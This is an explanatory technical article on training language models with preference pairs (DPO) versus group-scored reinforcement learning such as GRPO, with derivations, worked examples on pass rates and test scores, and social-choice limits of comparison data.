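# Limits of training on preference pairs: scalar rewards and long chains of thought

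## How training on preference pairs works

Training on preference pairs adjusts a language model that can already write fluent text. A developer collects two responses to a prompt and labels the better one "chosen" and the other "rejected". The labels record which response is better, but not by how much. The best-known method is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) derived in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a substitute for reinforcement learning that takes less compute. They tested it on film-review sentiment, summaries of forum posts and chat replies, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO, then the standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

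None of those tasks has a single right answer. Developers now also train models on mathematics and programming, where a program can grade every response. Researchers disagree about whether pairs are a good way to use such grades.

### The stages before and around it

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. This product is very small for a long response, so the formulas use its logarithm, which is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. Log-probabilities are never above zero, and a value closer to zero means a more likely response.

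After pre-training a model on a large body of text, developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning. They gather prompts with good responses and train the model to raise the log-probability of those responses, so it learns by imitation. The data contain no bad responses for the model to learn to avoid.

A reward model is a second neural network that gives each response a number, called a scalar reward. Developers train it on people's comparisons of responses and then use it in reinforcement learning, where the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely.

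For some tasks, the reward model can be replaced by a verifier, a program that checks a response, for instance by running tests on code or comparing a final answer with the known one. The verifier used in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) accepts 2/4 and 1/2 as the same answer and returns only yes or no. Other schemes grade more finely. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes a reproduction of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 in which a matching answer earned 2 points, a mismatched one −1.5 and a missing or unreadable one −2, plus or minus 1 point for format. Reinforcement learning on scores like these is called "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR).

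Mathematics and programming are also where models write long chains of thought. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before its answer, and a reasoning model is trained to write long ones, often thousands of tokens. Special markers often separate the reasoning from the final answer, as *BFS-PO* (2026) describes. A verifier that compares final answers checks only what comes after the reasoning, so the whole chain receives one grade.

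### From a reward to a loss on pairs

DPO starts from the same goal as reinforcement learning with a reward model. For a prompt x, the goal is to find the model π that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average reward r of the model's responses y. The second is a penalty for drifting away from the reference model, a frozen copy that usually comes from supervised fine-tuning. The Kullback–Leibler divergence in the penalty is the average, over the model's own responses, of the logarithm of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. Beta sets how strong the penalty is; Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default. The penalty is needed because a reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and because the model can otherwise collapse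 onto a few high-scoring responses.

This problem has an exact solution on paper. Writing the penalty as an average puts both terms under one average, and dividing by −β turns the task into minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}\right]$$

The denominator is the reference model's probability for each response, multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward. If those products summed to one, the expression would be a divergence between π and the distribution they form, and its minimum would lie where the two are equal. They do not sum to one, so the derivation divides them by their sum, Z(x). That changes the expression only by a constant, log Z(x), which does not depend on π. The best model is therefore

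$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

When beta is 0.1, the odds of a response with reward 1 against a response with reward 0 are e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as high in the ideal model as in the reference model. If the reference model answers a prompt correctly one time in eight, the ideal model answers it correctly more than 99.9% of the time.

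The trouble is Z(x), a sum over every response the model could possibly write. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the size of Llama 3's, there are more than 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ sequences of a thousand tokens. Sampling does not rescue the sum in general, because rare responses with very high rewards dominate it. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, calculated that with beta at 0.1 and normally distributed rewards, a usable estimate would take about 10⁴⁰ samples. (A verifier that returns only 1 or 0 is a kinder case, since Z(x) then depends on nothing but beta and the share of correct answers.)

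The way round the obstacle is to turn the solution inside out. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

So the reward of a response equals beta times the log of a probability ratio, plus an unknown amount that is the same for every response to that prompt. For two responses to one prompt, subtraction removes the unknown amount:

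$$r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}$$

Here c stands for chosen and r for rejected. DPO needs pairs so that Z(x) cancels. A single scored response leaves Z(x) in the equation, and two responses to different prompts leave two different Zs. A ranking of several responses to one prompt also works, and Rafailov and colleagues give that version in an appendix.

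What remains is to connect reward differences to data that record only a winner. The Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 method for analysing paired comparisons, assumes that the chance of preferring one response is a logistic function of the reward difference:

$$P(y_c\succ y_r\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. DPO puts the trained model in the place of the ideal one and maximises the probability of the recorded preferences. Beta times the log of a response's probability ratio between trained and reference model is the implicit reward of that response, written ρ. The margin m is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and the loss for a pair is

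$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma(m),\qquad m=\rho(y_c)-\rho(y_r),\qquad \rho(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Cancelling Z(x) does no harm in itself. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions that differ only by an amount fixed for each prompt produce the same preferences and the same ideal model. The subtracted equation still contains the size of the reward gap, which is lost only when the data record just the winner. Some later losses therefore keep the scores and fit the difference directly.

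The Bradley-Terry step also fits poorly with verifiers. It treats preferences as probabilistic, so the worse response sometimes wins. A verifier always ranks a right answer above a wrong one, and a probability of exactly 1 requires an infinite reward gap. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) points out that the loss is then lowest when the rejected response has probability zero, whatever the value of beta. In practice training stops long before that, but beta is no longer guaranteed to keep the policy close to the reference policy, as it was in the original objective.

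DPO can also differ from the original objective when data are scarce. Zeng and colleagues reproduce an example with three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference model generates A and B equally often and never generates C, and the data contain one pair, in which A is preferred to B. A model can reach the lowest possible DPO loss by reducing B's probability to zero, even if some of that probability moves to C. The original objective rules this out because the penalty for giving C any probability would be infinite.

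### One pair with numbers

The gradient of the loss gives the direction of each update:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,(g_c-g_r)$$

Here g_c is the change in the model's parameters that raises the chosen response's log-probability fastest, and g_r is the same for the rejected response. Gradient descent raises the chosen response's log-probability and lowers the rejected one's. The factor σ(−m) is a weight between 0 and 1. It is near 1 when the implicit rewards put the pair in the wrong order and shrinks as the margin grows. Rafailov and colleagues found this weight important. When they raised the probability of chosen responses and lowered that of rejected ones without it, the model answered summarisation prompts with long repetitions of the word "when".

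Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −120 and the rejected one −115, with beta at 0.1. Training starts from the reference model, so at first both models assign the same log-probabilities. The right-hand column shows an unusually large single update.

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, chosen | −120 | −118 |
| Log-probability, rejected | −115 | −119 |
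| Implicit reward, chosen | 0 | 0.2 |
| Implicit reward, rejected | 0 | −0.4 |
| Margin | 0 | 0.6 |
| Loss | 0.693 | 0.437 |
| Gradient weight | 0.5 | 0.354 |

At the start, the model is about 150 times as likely to write the rejected response as the chosen one, yet the margin is zero because it measures change from the reference model. The loss depends only on the margin. If the log-probability of the chosen response had fallen to −122 and that of the rejected one to −123, the margin would again be 0.6 and the loss 0.437, even though the chosen response would have become less likely.

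Computing the loss for a pair requires the log-probability of each of the two responses under both the model being trained and the frozen model, which makes four numbers. In *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training, Lambert writes the loss in four lines of code. He notes that computing the frozen model's numbers once in advance cuts peak memory by about half.

### Scoring a group of answers

The main alternative for reasoning models is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its predecessor, PPO, trains an extra network about the size of the language model to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO replaces that network's estimate with the average score of several responses to the same prompt, 64 in the original experiments. A response's advantage is its score minus this average. Training makes responses with a positive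 advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

If a verifier gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and one of eight sampled answers is correct, the average reward is 0.125. The correct answer has an advantage of 0.875 and each of the seven wrong ones has −0.125, so the eight advantages sum to zero. If four of the eight were correct, each correct answer would have an advantage of only 0.5. The pass rate, the share of the model's answers that the verifier accepts, therefore affects how strongly GRPO reinforces a correct answer.

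The original method also divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation, which is 0.331 here. That gives 2.65 for the correct answer and −0.38 for the others. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the result depends on the convention for the standard deviation, and dividing the sum of squared deviations by seven instead of eight would give 2.47 and −0.35. Lanchantin and colleagues use the plain difference, without dividing by the standard deviation.

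A developer using DPO would form a pair from the same eight answers. In the procedure of Lanchantin and colleagues, the program picks a correct answer at random as chosen and a wrong one at random as rejected. The other six wrong answers play no part in that update. If all eight were correct, or all wrong, the program could not form a pair and would skip the prompt. GRPO would get no training signal from that prompt either, because every advantage would be zero.

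### Where the responses come from

DPO usually trains on responses written before training begins, though neither its loss nor the pair format requires this. Lanchantin and colleagues describe the age of the responses with one number, s, the number of training updates between refreshes of the model that writes them. Offline training never refreshes that model, so every response comes from the starting model. Online training refreshes it at every update (s = 1). Anything in between is semi-online, and they tried values of 5, 10 and 100. On mathematics, online and semi-online DPO did better than offline DPO.

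Accounts of DPO's weaknesses often fail to separate the loss from the source of the training samples. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) lists as a limitation that DPO cannot discover better responses by sampling from the model during training. This applies only to offline DPO, since online DPO takes each pair from the current model. The comparison in *DeepSeekMath* has the same problem. It trained DPO on responses from the starting model and GRPO on fresh ones, so a difference in results could come from the loss, the use of pairs or the age of the samples.

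The same work includes a cleaner test of sample age alone, without preference pairs. A 1.3-billion-parameter model was fine-tuned on its own correct answers, which came from the starting model in one run and from the current model in the other. The two runs performed similarly early on, but the run with fresh samples did clearly better later. This fits the mechanism, because the current model writes much the same things as the starting model at first and diverges from it as training goes on.

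### The two alleged limits

One criticism of preference pairs is that they discard scores. A developer with a reward model or a test suite has a number for every response, but a pair records only which of two responses is better. Matrenok and colleagues object that the loss pushes one response down even when both are better than what the model currently writes. *Surgical Post-Training* (2026) goes further and claims that relative ranking is unsuitable for reasoning altogether. It argues that a reasoning answer is either right or wrong and that a correct one needs a high probability, whereas DPO only requires its probability to rise relative to that of the incorrect one.

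Discarding the size of score gaps matters less for some graders than for others. When a verifier returns only 1 or 0, a pair of one right and one wrong answer already fixes both scores, and only the pass rate and the unused answers are lost. One of the first DPO experiments tested pairs made from finer-grained scores. Rafailov and colleagues sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 film-review openings, scored them with a sentiment classifier and turned each set of four into all six possible pairs. DPO reached a higher reward than PPO at a given divergence from the reference model, even when PPO received the classifier's scores directly. The texts were short and the task easy, so the result is weak evidence about long reasoning, but it shows that discarding the size of the gaps does not always hurt performance.

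The other complaint is about long responses. Xiao, Wang and colleagues write in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, which covers work up to September 2025, that DPO penalises the entire output if a long chain of reasoning contains a single mistake. A rejected response of 5,000 tokens may be sound for the first 4,000, but the loss still pushes down the log-probability of every token. Xiao and colleagues contrast this with reinforcement learning that uses an extra network to assign credit token by token. GRPO has no such network. When it grades only the outcome, as in the example of the eight answers, it gives every token in a response the same advantage, whether the token belongs to a sound step or a faulty one.

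## Turning scores into pairs, and what is lost

In most recipes for making preference pairs from scores, the developer samples several responses to each prompt, scores them, marks a higher-scoring one as chosen and a lower-scoring one as rejected, and skips any prompt whose responses all have the same score. When the scores come from a reward model, developers commonly pair the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one, often out of only five, as Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) explain in *Finding the Sweet Spot*.

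A developer with a verifier pairs a right answer with a wrong one. In the experiments for *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning*, a model wrote eight answers to each of 12,000 maths problems. A pattern-matching program identified the correct answers, and the researchers discarded every problem whose eight answers were all right or all wrong.

### Eight programs for one problem

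Suppose a model writes eight programs for one coding problem, and we run 20 tests on each. The last row of the table shows each program's advantage under GRPO, which is its test score minus the average of 0.575.

| Program | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests passed | 20 | 19 | 18 | 12 | 11 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Test score | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
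| Advantage | 0.425 | 0.375 | 0.325 | 0.025 | −0.025 | −0.075 | −0.475 | −0.575 |

Best-versus-worst pairing gives one pair, A over H. Random pairing draws any two programs with different scores, so all 28 possible pairs can occur. Threshold pairing keeps only pairs that meet a minimum standard. If the developer requires a gap of at least 10 tests, 11 of the 28 pairs qualify, including F over H, in which the chosen program fails half the tests. If the developer instead requires the chosen program to pass at least 18 tests and the rejected one at most 10, nine pairs qualify.

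Whichever rule the developer uses, the pairs don't record the size of the gap between scores. A passes one more test than B and 20 more than H, but both pairs start with a margin of 0 and a gradient weight of 0.5. DPO therefore initially pushes B down with the same weight as a program that fails every test, even though B may contain only one small bug.

There is some evidence that finer labels help. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) compared reward models trained on plain better-or-worse labels with others trained on labels with three, five or more levels. It found that finer labels made the reward models more accurate, including on kinds of data not seen in training. It did not test DPO, so it supports the point only indirectly.

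A pair also doesn't show whether its two programs are good or bad. DPO pushes up a program that fails 18 of 20 tests in the pair G over H, and pushes down one that passes 19 in A over B. GRPO would do the opposite in both cases, because it compares each program with the group's average. In 12 of the 28 pairs, both programs are on the same side of the average, so DPO pushes one of them in the opposite direction from GRPO.

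Over many random pairs, these opposing pushes partly cancel. At the first update every pair has the same weight, so the net push on a program depends on how many programs it beats minus how many beat it. That gives +7 for A, +5 for B, +3 for C, +1 for D, down to −7 for H. These pushes preserve the order of the programs but not the spacing between their scores. A and B are one test apart and C and D are six apart, but the pushes differ by the same amount in both pairs.

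Best-versus-worst pairing avoids pairs of two good or two bad programs, but it wastes the other six programs the model has already generated. *GroupDPO* (2026) found that, on maths tasks, losses that used a whole group of responses did better than DPO on a single pair. With a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, results mostly improved as the group grew from two responses to eight, but at 16 they barely improved further or got slightly worse.

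Finally, pairing discards how much one prompt matters relative to another. Suppose that on a second problem every program passes either 9 or 10 tests. Best-versus-worst pairing turns this problem into a pair with the same starting weight as A over H, although the model has almost nothing to learn from it. GRPO on plain score differences would give no program there an advantage above 0.05. The original GRPO, however, is little better than DPO on this point, because it divides by the standard deviation, which stretches small differences to the same scale as large ones.

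### When the verifier only says right or wrong

With a verifier that returns only 1 or 0, a right-wrong pair loses just the unused samples and the pass rate p.

A short derivation shows how much the pass rate should matter to a developer who wants to raise it. Let r(y) be 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one, and let g(y) be the gradient of the response's log-probability. The pass rate is the total probability of the correct responses. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so

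$$\nabla_\theta p=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(y)\,g(y)=p\,\bar g_+$$

Here ḡ₊ is the average of g over the model's correct responses, and ḡ₋ is the average over its incorrect ones. The probabilities of all responses always sum to one, so the average of g over all responses is zero:

$$p\,\bar g_+ +(1-p)\,\bar g_-=0$$

The next step splits pḡ₊ into (1−p)·pḡ₊ and p·pḡ₊. In the second part, the zero-sum equation allows −(1−p)ḡ₋ to replace pḡ₊. The result is

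$$\nabla_\theta p=p(1-p)\,(\bar g_+-\bar g_-)$$

The bracket gives the direction, towards correct responses and away from incorrect ones. The factor p(1−p) gives the weight, which is largest when the model solves the problem half the time.

Bay and Yearick (2026) prove a matching result for finite groups in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. If k of G sampled answers are correct, GRPO without division by the standard deviation multiplies the difference between the two averages by k(G−k)/G². The original GRPO multiplies it by the square root of that number.

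The average DPO update initially has the same direction. The gradient weight is 0.5 at the first update, so pairing a random correct answer with a random incorrect one gives an average update of (β/2)(ḡ₊ − ḡ₋), which does not include the pass rate. This holds exactly only for responses sampled from the starting model, and only at the first update, because each pair's weight then changes with its margin.

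The pass rate p does affect whether a pair exists, because eight samples include both a right and a wrong answer with probability 1 − p⁸ − (1−p)⁸. The table compares a problem the model solves half the time with one it solves 5% of the time.

| | p = 0.5 | p = 0.05 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight in the gradient of the pass rate | 0.25 | 0.0475 | 5.3 |
| Average weight in the original GRPO, eight samples | 0.464 | 0.117 | 3.9 |
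| Starting weight of a DPO pair, in units of β | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Chance that eight samples yield a pair | 99% | 34% | 2.9 |
| Average DPO weight per prompt, in units of β | 0.496 | 0.168 | 2.9 |

Skipping prompts without contrast therefore restores part of the missing weighting. The easier problem gets 2.9 times the weight of the harder one, compared with 5.3 times in the true gradient. Sampling until every problem had a pair would bring the ratio back to 1.

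Prompts without contrast are common. Bay and Yearick used a set of 215,608 maths problems, each with a record of how often Llama 3.1 8B solved it in 64 attempts. They calculated that 44% of the problems would give no contrast with eight samples per problem, and 17% would still give none with 64.

Giving hard problems relatively more weight is not obviously harmful. Bay and Yearick simulated training on 6,000 prompts with realistic pass rates. The original GRPO, which gives more weight to very hard and very easy prompts than the true gradient does, raised the average pass rate on the hardest quarter to 0.99, compared with 0.88 without the division by the standard deviation. The simulation used a single adjustable number for each prompt in place of a language model, so progress on one prompt could not affect another.

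In experiments with real models, training on pairs also does not consistently give worse results. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* compares DPO with an offline method that scores each answer separately as +1 or −1. The figures are average percentage accuracies on either seven maths benchmarks or three programming benchmarks.

| Model and task | Before training | DPO | Individual scores |
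|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base, maths | 38.8 | 47.9 | 46.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, maths | 43.6 | 45.6 | 47.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, maths | 29.6 | 29.7 | 29.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, programming | 32.0 | 40.3 | 40.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, programming | 23.3 | 26.1 | 26.0 |

The two methods use different losses, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of pairing. But if pairing right and wrong answers lost something essential, DPO would probably score lower than the other method in every row.

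### GRPO with two samples

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) subtitled their paper *It Takes Two* "Your GRPO Is Secretly DPO" because of this shared direction. They cut GRPO's group to two samples per prompt. If one answer is right and the other wrong, their advantages are +1 and −1. If both are right or both are wrong, the advantages are zero and the prompt contributes nothing.

If a problem's pass rate is p, two sampled answers will be one correct and one wrong with probability 2p(1−p), which is 50% when p is 0.5 and 9.5% when p is 0.05. Every pair has the same weight, but the harder problem produces pairs 5.3 times less often, which is exactly how the gradient of the pass rate weights the two problems. With DPO, a developer who drew two answers per prompt and skipped the prompts where both were correct or both were wrong would get a first update that, on average, equals β times the gradient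 of the pass rate. The pass rate is therefore lost when the developer draws eight answers and keeps one pair however many were correct, not because of the pair format itself.

Wu and colleagues compared groups of two with groups of 16 on three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The smaller groups kept 98.1% of the average performance on five maths benchmarks, with 12.5% of the samples and 21% of the training time. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 47.2% on the MATH-500 benchmark before training, 75.2% after training with groups of two and 75.9% with groups of 16.

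Some individual differences are larger than the average. After training on another set of problems, the same Qwen model scored 64.8% on the AMC 2023 competition with groups of two and 69.7% with groups of 16. One of the 1.5-billion-parameter models solved 46.8% of the AIME 2025 problems at least once in 32 attempts after training with groups of two, and 56.4% after training with groups of 16.

These results show that right-wrong pairs can provide most of the training signal, but not that offline DPO would do as well. GRPO with two samples still trains on fresh responses and uses a different loss from DPO. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) includes a theorem that the two methods are equivalent "up to positive weighting". However, an update adds up many pairs, so changing their relative weights can change its overall direction.

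The case for two samples also depends on right-or-wrong scores, and Wu and colleagues leave continuous scores to future work. With groups of two, GRPO discards the size of the gap between scores, as DPO does. Dividing by the standard deviation turns any gap into advantages of +1 and −1, so programs A and B would get the same advantages as A and H. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) also shows that GRPO with groups of two depends only on which response scores higher.

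### Labels that are always certain

The Bradley-Terry model can recover the size of the gap between two responses if the comparisons are noisy. If people prefer one response 80% of the time, the model gives a reward difference of log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. Comparisons based on a test suite have no such noise. Program A beats both B and H every time, so repeating either comparison reveals nothing about the size of the gap. This leaves open whether perfect comparisons among many different responses would be enough.

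Labels that are always certain also require an infinite reward gap. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) showed in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* why no choice of β can then protect the rejected response. If Δr is the reward difference, the ideal model satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_r\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_c\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}\,e^{-\Delta r/\beta}$$

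As Δr grows without limit, the right-hand side falls to zero for every value of β.

The original objective has no such problem with a verifier, because the reward difference between a right and a wrong answer is exactly 1. The best model for that objective has a margin of 1 on every right-wrong pair. DPO's loss keeps falling past that point:

| Margin | Loss | Gradient weight | Change in the odds of chosen against rejected, β = 0.1 |
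|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.5 | none |
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.269 | 22,000 times |
| 3 | 0.049 | 0.047 | 10¹³ times |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 5 × 10²¹ times |

The shrinking weight slows training but never reverses it. In practice, the final margin depends on the learning rate and the number of updates. Early stopping can limit the damage, and some other losses give the margin a finite target.

Human labels can cause the same problem when there are few of them. Suppose 80% of people would prefer one response to the other. If three people judge the pair, there is a 51% chance that all three choose that response, which makes the preference look certain. If only one person judges the pair, the preference always looks certain. Collecting more labels fixes this for human preferences, but a verifier gives the same verdict every time the developer runs it.

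Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback avoids this problem partly by accident. Its separate reward model never fits the labels perfectly, so the rewards stay finite and the penalty keeps working. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks that protection. The researchers tested simple problems with a few options, so their experiments show the mechanism but not how much it harms a language model. In maths, right and wrong answers share many tokens, so driving the wrong ones towards zero probability can also make the right ones less likely.

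### Which responses make the best pairs

Xiao, Ye and colleagues ran the most detailed test of pair selection covered here, using chat prompts. They trained four versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with DPO, scored the responses with a reward model, and measured how often an automatic judge preferred the trained models' answers on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 questions.

They first paired the best sample for each prompt with the worst. Raising the number of samples per prompt from 5 to 200 did not steadily improve the models, and some got worse. They then drew 200 samples per prompt and picked out seven: the best, the worst, and those closest to the mean score and to one and two standard deviations on either side of it. These seven make 21 possible pairs. They trained each of four models on each kind of pair, which produced 84 trained models.

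The best results came from pairing a chosen response at the top, or two standard deviations above the mean, with a rejected response two standard deviations below the mean. The table gives win rates for the instruction-tuned Llama model, adjusted for the judge's preference for long answers.

| Chosen | Rejected | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two standard deviations above the mean | Two below | 48.2% |
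| Best | Two below | 48.1% |
| Best | Worst | 43.1% |
| Two above | One above | 34.6% |
| Best | Two above | 25.9% |
| Two below | Worst | 25.4% |

Training on pairs with similar scores gave the lowest win rates, whether both responses were good or both were bad. A wide gap in scores clearly helped, but the widest gap, between the best and worst responses, did not give the highest win rate. Those best-versus-worst pairs also produced the lowest training loss, which Xiao, Ye and colleagues read as a possible sign of overfitting.

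They recommend a simpler rule for practical use: take the best of all the samples as the chosen response and the worst of five random ones as the rejected response. With 400 samples per prompt, this gave a win rate of 49.1%, compared with 42.0% for best-versus-worst pairing. Much of that advantage comes from how poorly best-versus-worst pairing does with 400 samples. Earlier researchers had reached 48.2% with the same pairing on only five samples, so using 80 times as many samples with the new rule added less than one percentage point.

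These findings may not carry over to maths and programming. A right-or-wrong verifier gives every wrong answer the same score, so there is no worst answer to avoid. A test suite can rank failing programs, and there it is at least plausible that the worst one should not be used as the rejected program. A program that passes no tests may simply contain a typing error, and the model would learn little about solving the problem from a pair that includes it. In the eight-program example, that would favour F or G over H as the rejected program. A developer could test this at little expense by training on both kinds of pair.

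Every rule also depends on the scores being right. Xiao, Ye and colleagues warn that an inaccurate reward model can make their method perform worse or introduce bias. Verifiers have the same weakness when they check only part of what matters. A program can pass all 20 tests and fail on an untested input, and a faulty chain of reasoning can end in the right number. The recipe then puts a flawed response on the chosen side of the pair.

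The risk is greatest on hard problems. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. If the model solves a problem half the time, about 5% of the accepted answers are wrong. If it solves the problem 5% of the time, nearly half are. Even if it never solves the problem, there is a 34% chance that the checker accepts at least one of eight answers, which gives the developer a pair of two wrong answers. Switching to GRPO would not help, because it would reinforce the same false successes. A developer can reduce them by adding tests, or by leaving out problems on which the checker accepts very few answers, though this filter also removes some hard problems that the model did solve.

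## Whether perfect and unlimited comparisons would be enough

A developer who could compare any two responses without limit or error would know how all responses rank, but might still not know which of two models is better.

Programs A, D and H from the earlier example show why even perfect comparisons may not be enough. A model that writes A half the time (20 tests passed) and H the other half (none) passes 10 tests on average. A model that always writes D passes 12, so it is better. If D passed 8 tests instead, the first model would be better, yet D would still lose to A and beat H. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) uses an example of this form to prove that noiseless comparisons can leave the best choice undetermined. Adding more programs does not help, because thousands of comparisons might reveal that D beats 60% of all programs, but not how many tests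 it passes.

The size of the gaps matters here because each model does better in one case and worse in another. If a model could write the best response every time, a ranking would be enough to train it. Two papers from 2025 argue that real training involves trade-offs between prompts, so training on comparisons is limited no matter how many the developer collects. Their results cover every method that learns only which response is better, including DPO, whether offline or online, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) with a reward model trained on comparisons. They do not cover methods that use the scores themselves.

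### Prompts as voters

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, assume that pre-training gives a model a stock of strategies for answering prompts, and that post-training only changes which strategy the model uses for which prompt. This view is debated but has some support. Reasoning behaviours already appear in models before post-training, and reinforcement learning on a single example can work well.

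A model can only partly tell prompts apart, so it has to use the same strategy for many of them. For instance, it may not be able to tell from a maths problem whether a quick direct solution will do or it should check every step. Choosing one strategy for a group of prompts is then like holding an election in which the strategies are the candidates, the prompts are the voters, and the ranking of strategies for each prompt is a ballot.

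In the simplest case, a model cannot distinguish three prompts at all and must use one strategy for all of them. These scores fit the example that Zhao and colleagues give:

| Strategy | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Total score | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 2 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 3 |

Borda counting, an 18th-century voting rule, gives each of three candidates 2 points for a first place, 1 for a second place and none for last. A wins with 4 points, although C has the highest total score. C, which Zhao and colleagues call a compromise candidate, never comes first, but it does nearly as well as the best strategy on two prompts and fairly well on the third. If the model could distinguish the prompts, it would use A on the first two and B on the third, for a total score of 3, and rankings alone would be enough to find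 that solution.

A different voting rule would not fix the problem. Any rule that picks C here must also pick C if it scored only 0.1 on every prompt, because the rankings would be the same. C's total would then be 0.3, compared with 2 for A.

The standard measure of this loss is distortion, the best achievable utility divided by the utility obtained. Utility here means whatever the developer wants to maximise, such as the average test score. Borda's choice in the table has a distortion of 2.6/2, or 1.3. Results about distortion usually give its worst case over all scores that fit the same rankings.

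A reward model does not avoid this loss, even though it gives every response a number. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, set out a proof that Bradley-Terry training ranks responses in the same order as Borda counting, given unlimited comparisons and a separate adjustable score for each response. At the minimum of the loss, each response's predicted win rate against a random opponent z equals its actual win rate:

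$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[P(y\succ z)\big]$$

The left side rises with r(y), so a higher win rate always means a higher reward. In the table, A beats B, A beats C, and C beats B, each on two prompts out of three. A reward model that cannot distinguish the prompts would therefore give A a reward of 0.47, C 0 and B −0.47, whether C's real scores were 0.9 or 0.1. DPO fits the same loss with implicit rewards, so under the same ideal conditions it would raise A's probability most relative to the reference model.

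### How large the loss can be

The main theorem of Zhao and colleagues applies to any pretrained model and any training algorithm. Even if the algorithm receives a correct comparison of every pair of strategies on every prompt, the trained model's distortion is at least of order √m for some goal, where m is the number of strategies. The theorem does not specify the constant in front of √m. It assumes there are far more possible prompts than strategies, and far more than the model can tell apart. It holds even if the utilities lie between 0 and 1 and each prompt's utilities add up to 1.

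A simplified version of the proof, with 100 strategies, shows where the loss comes from. It divides the prompts into ten groups that the model cannot tell apart, so any category the model learns contains about equal numbers from each group. Strategy 1 ranks first for prompts in the first group, strategy 2 for prompts in the second, and so on. Within a category, the algorithm must give at least one of these ten strategies a probability of 10% or less.

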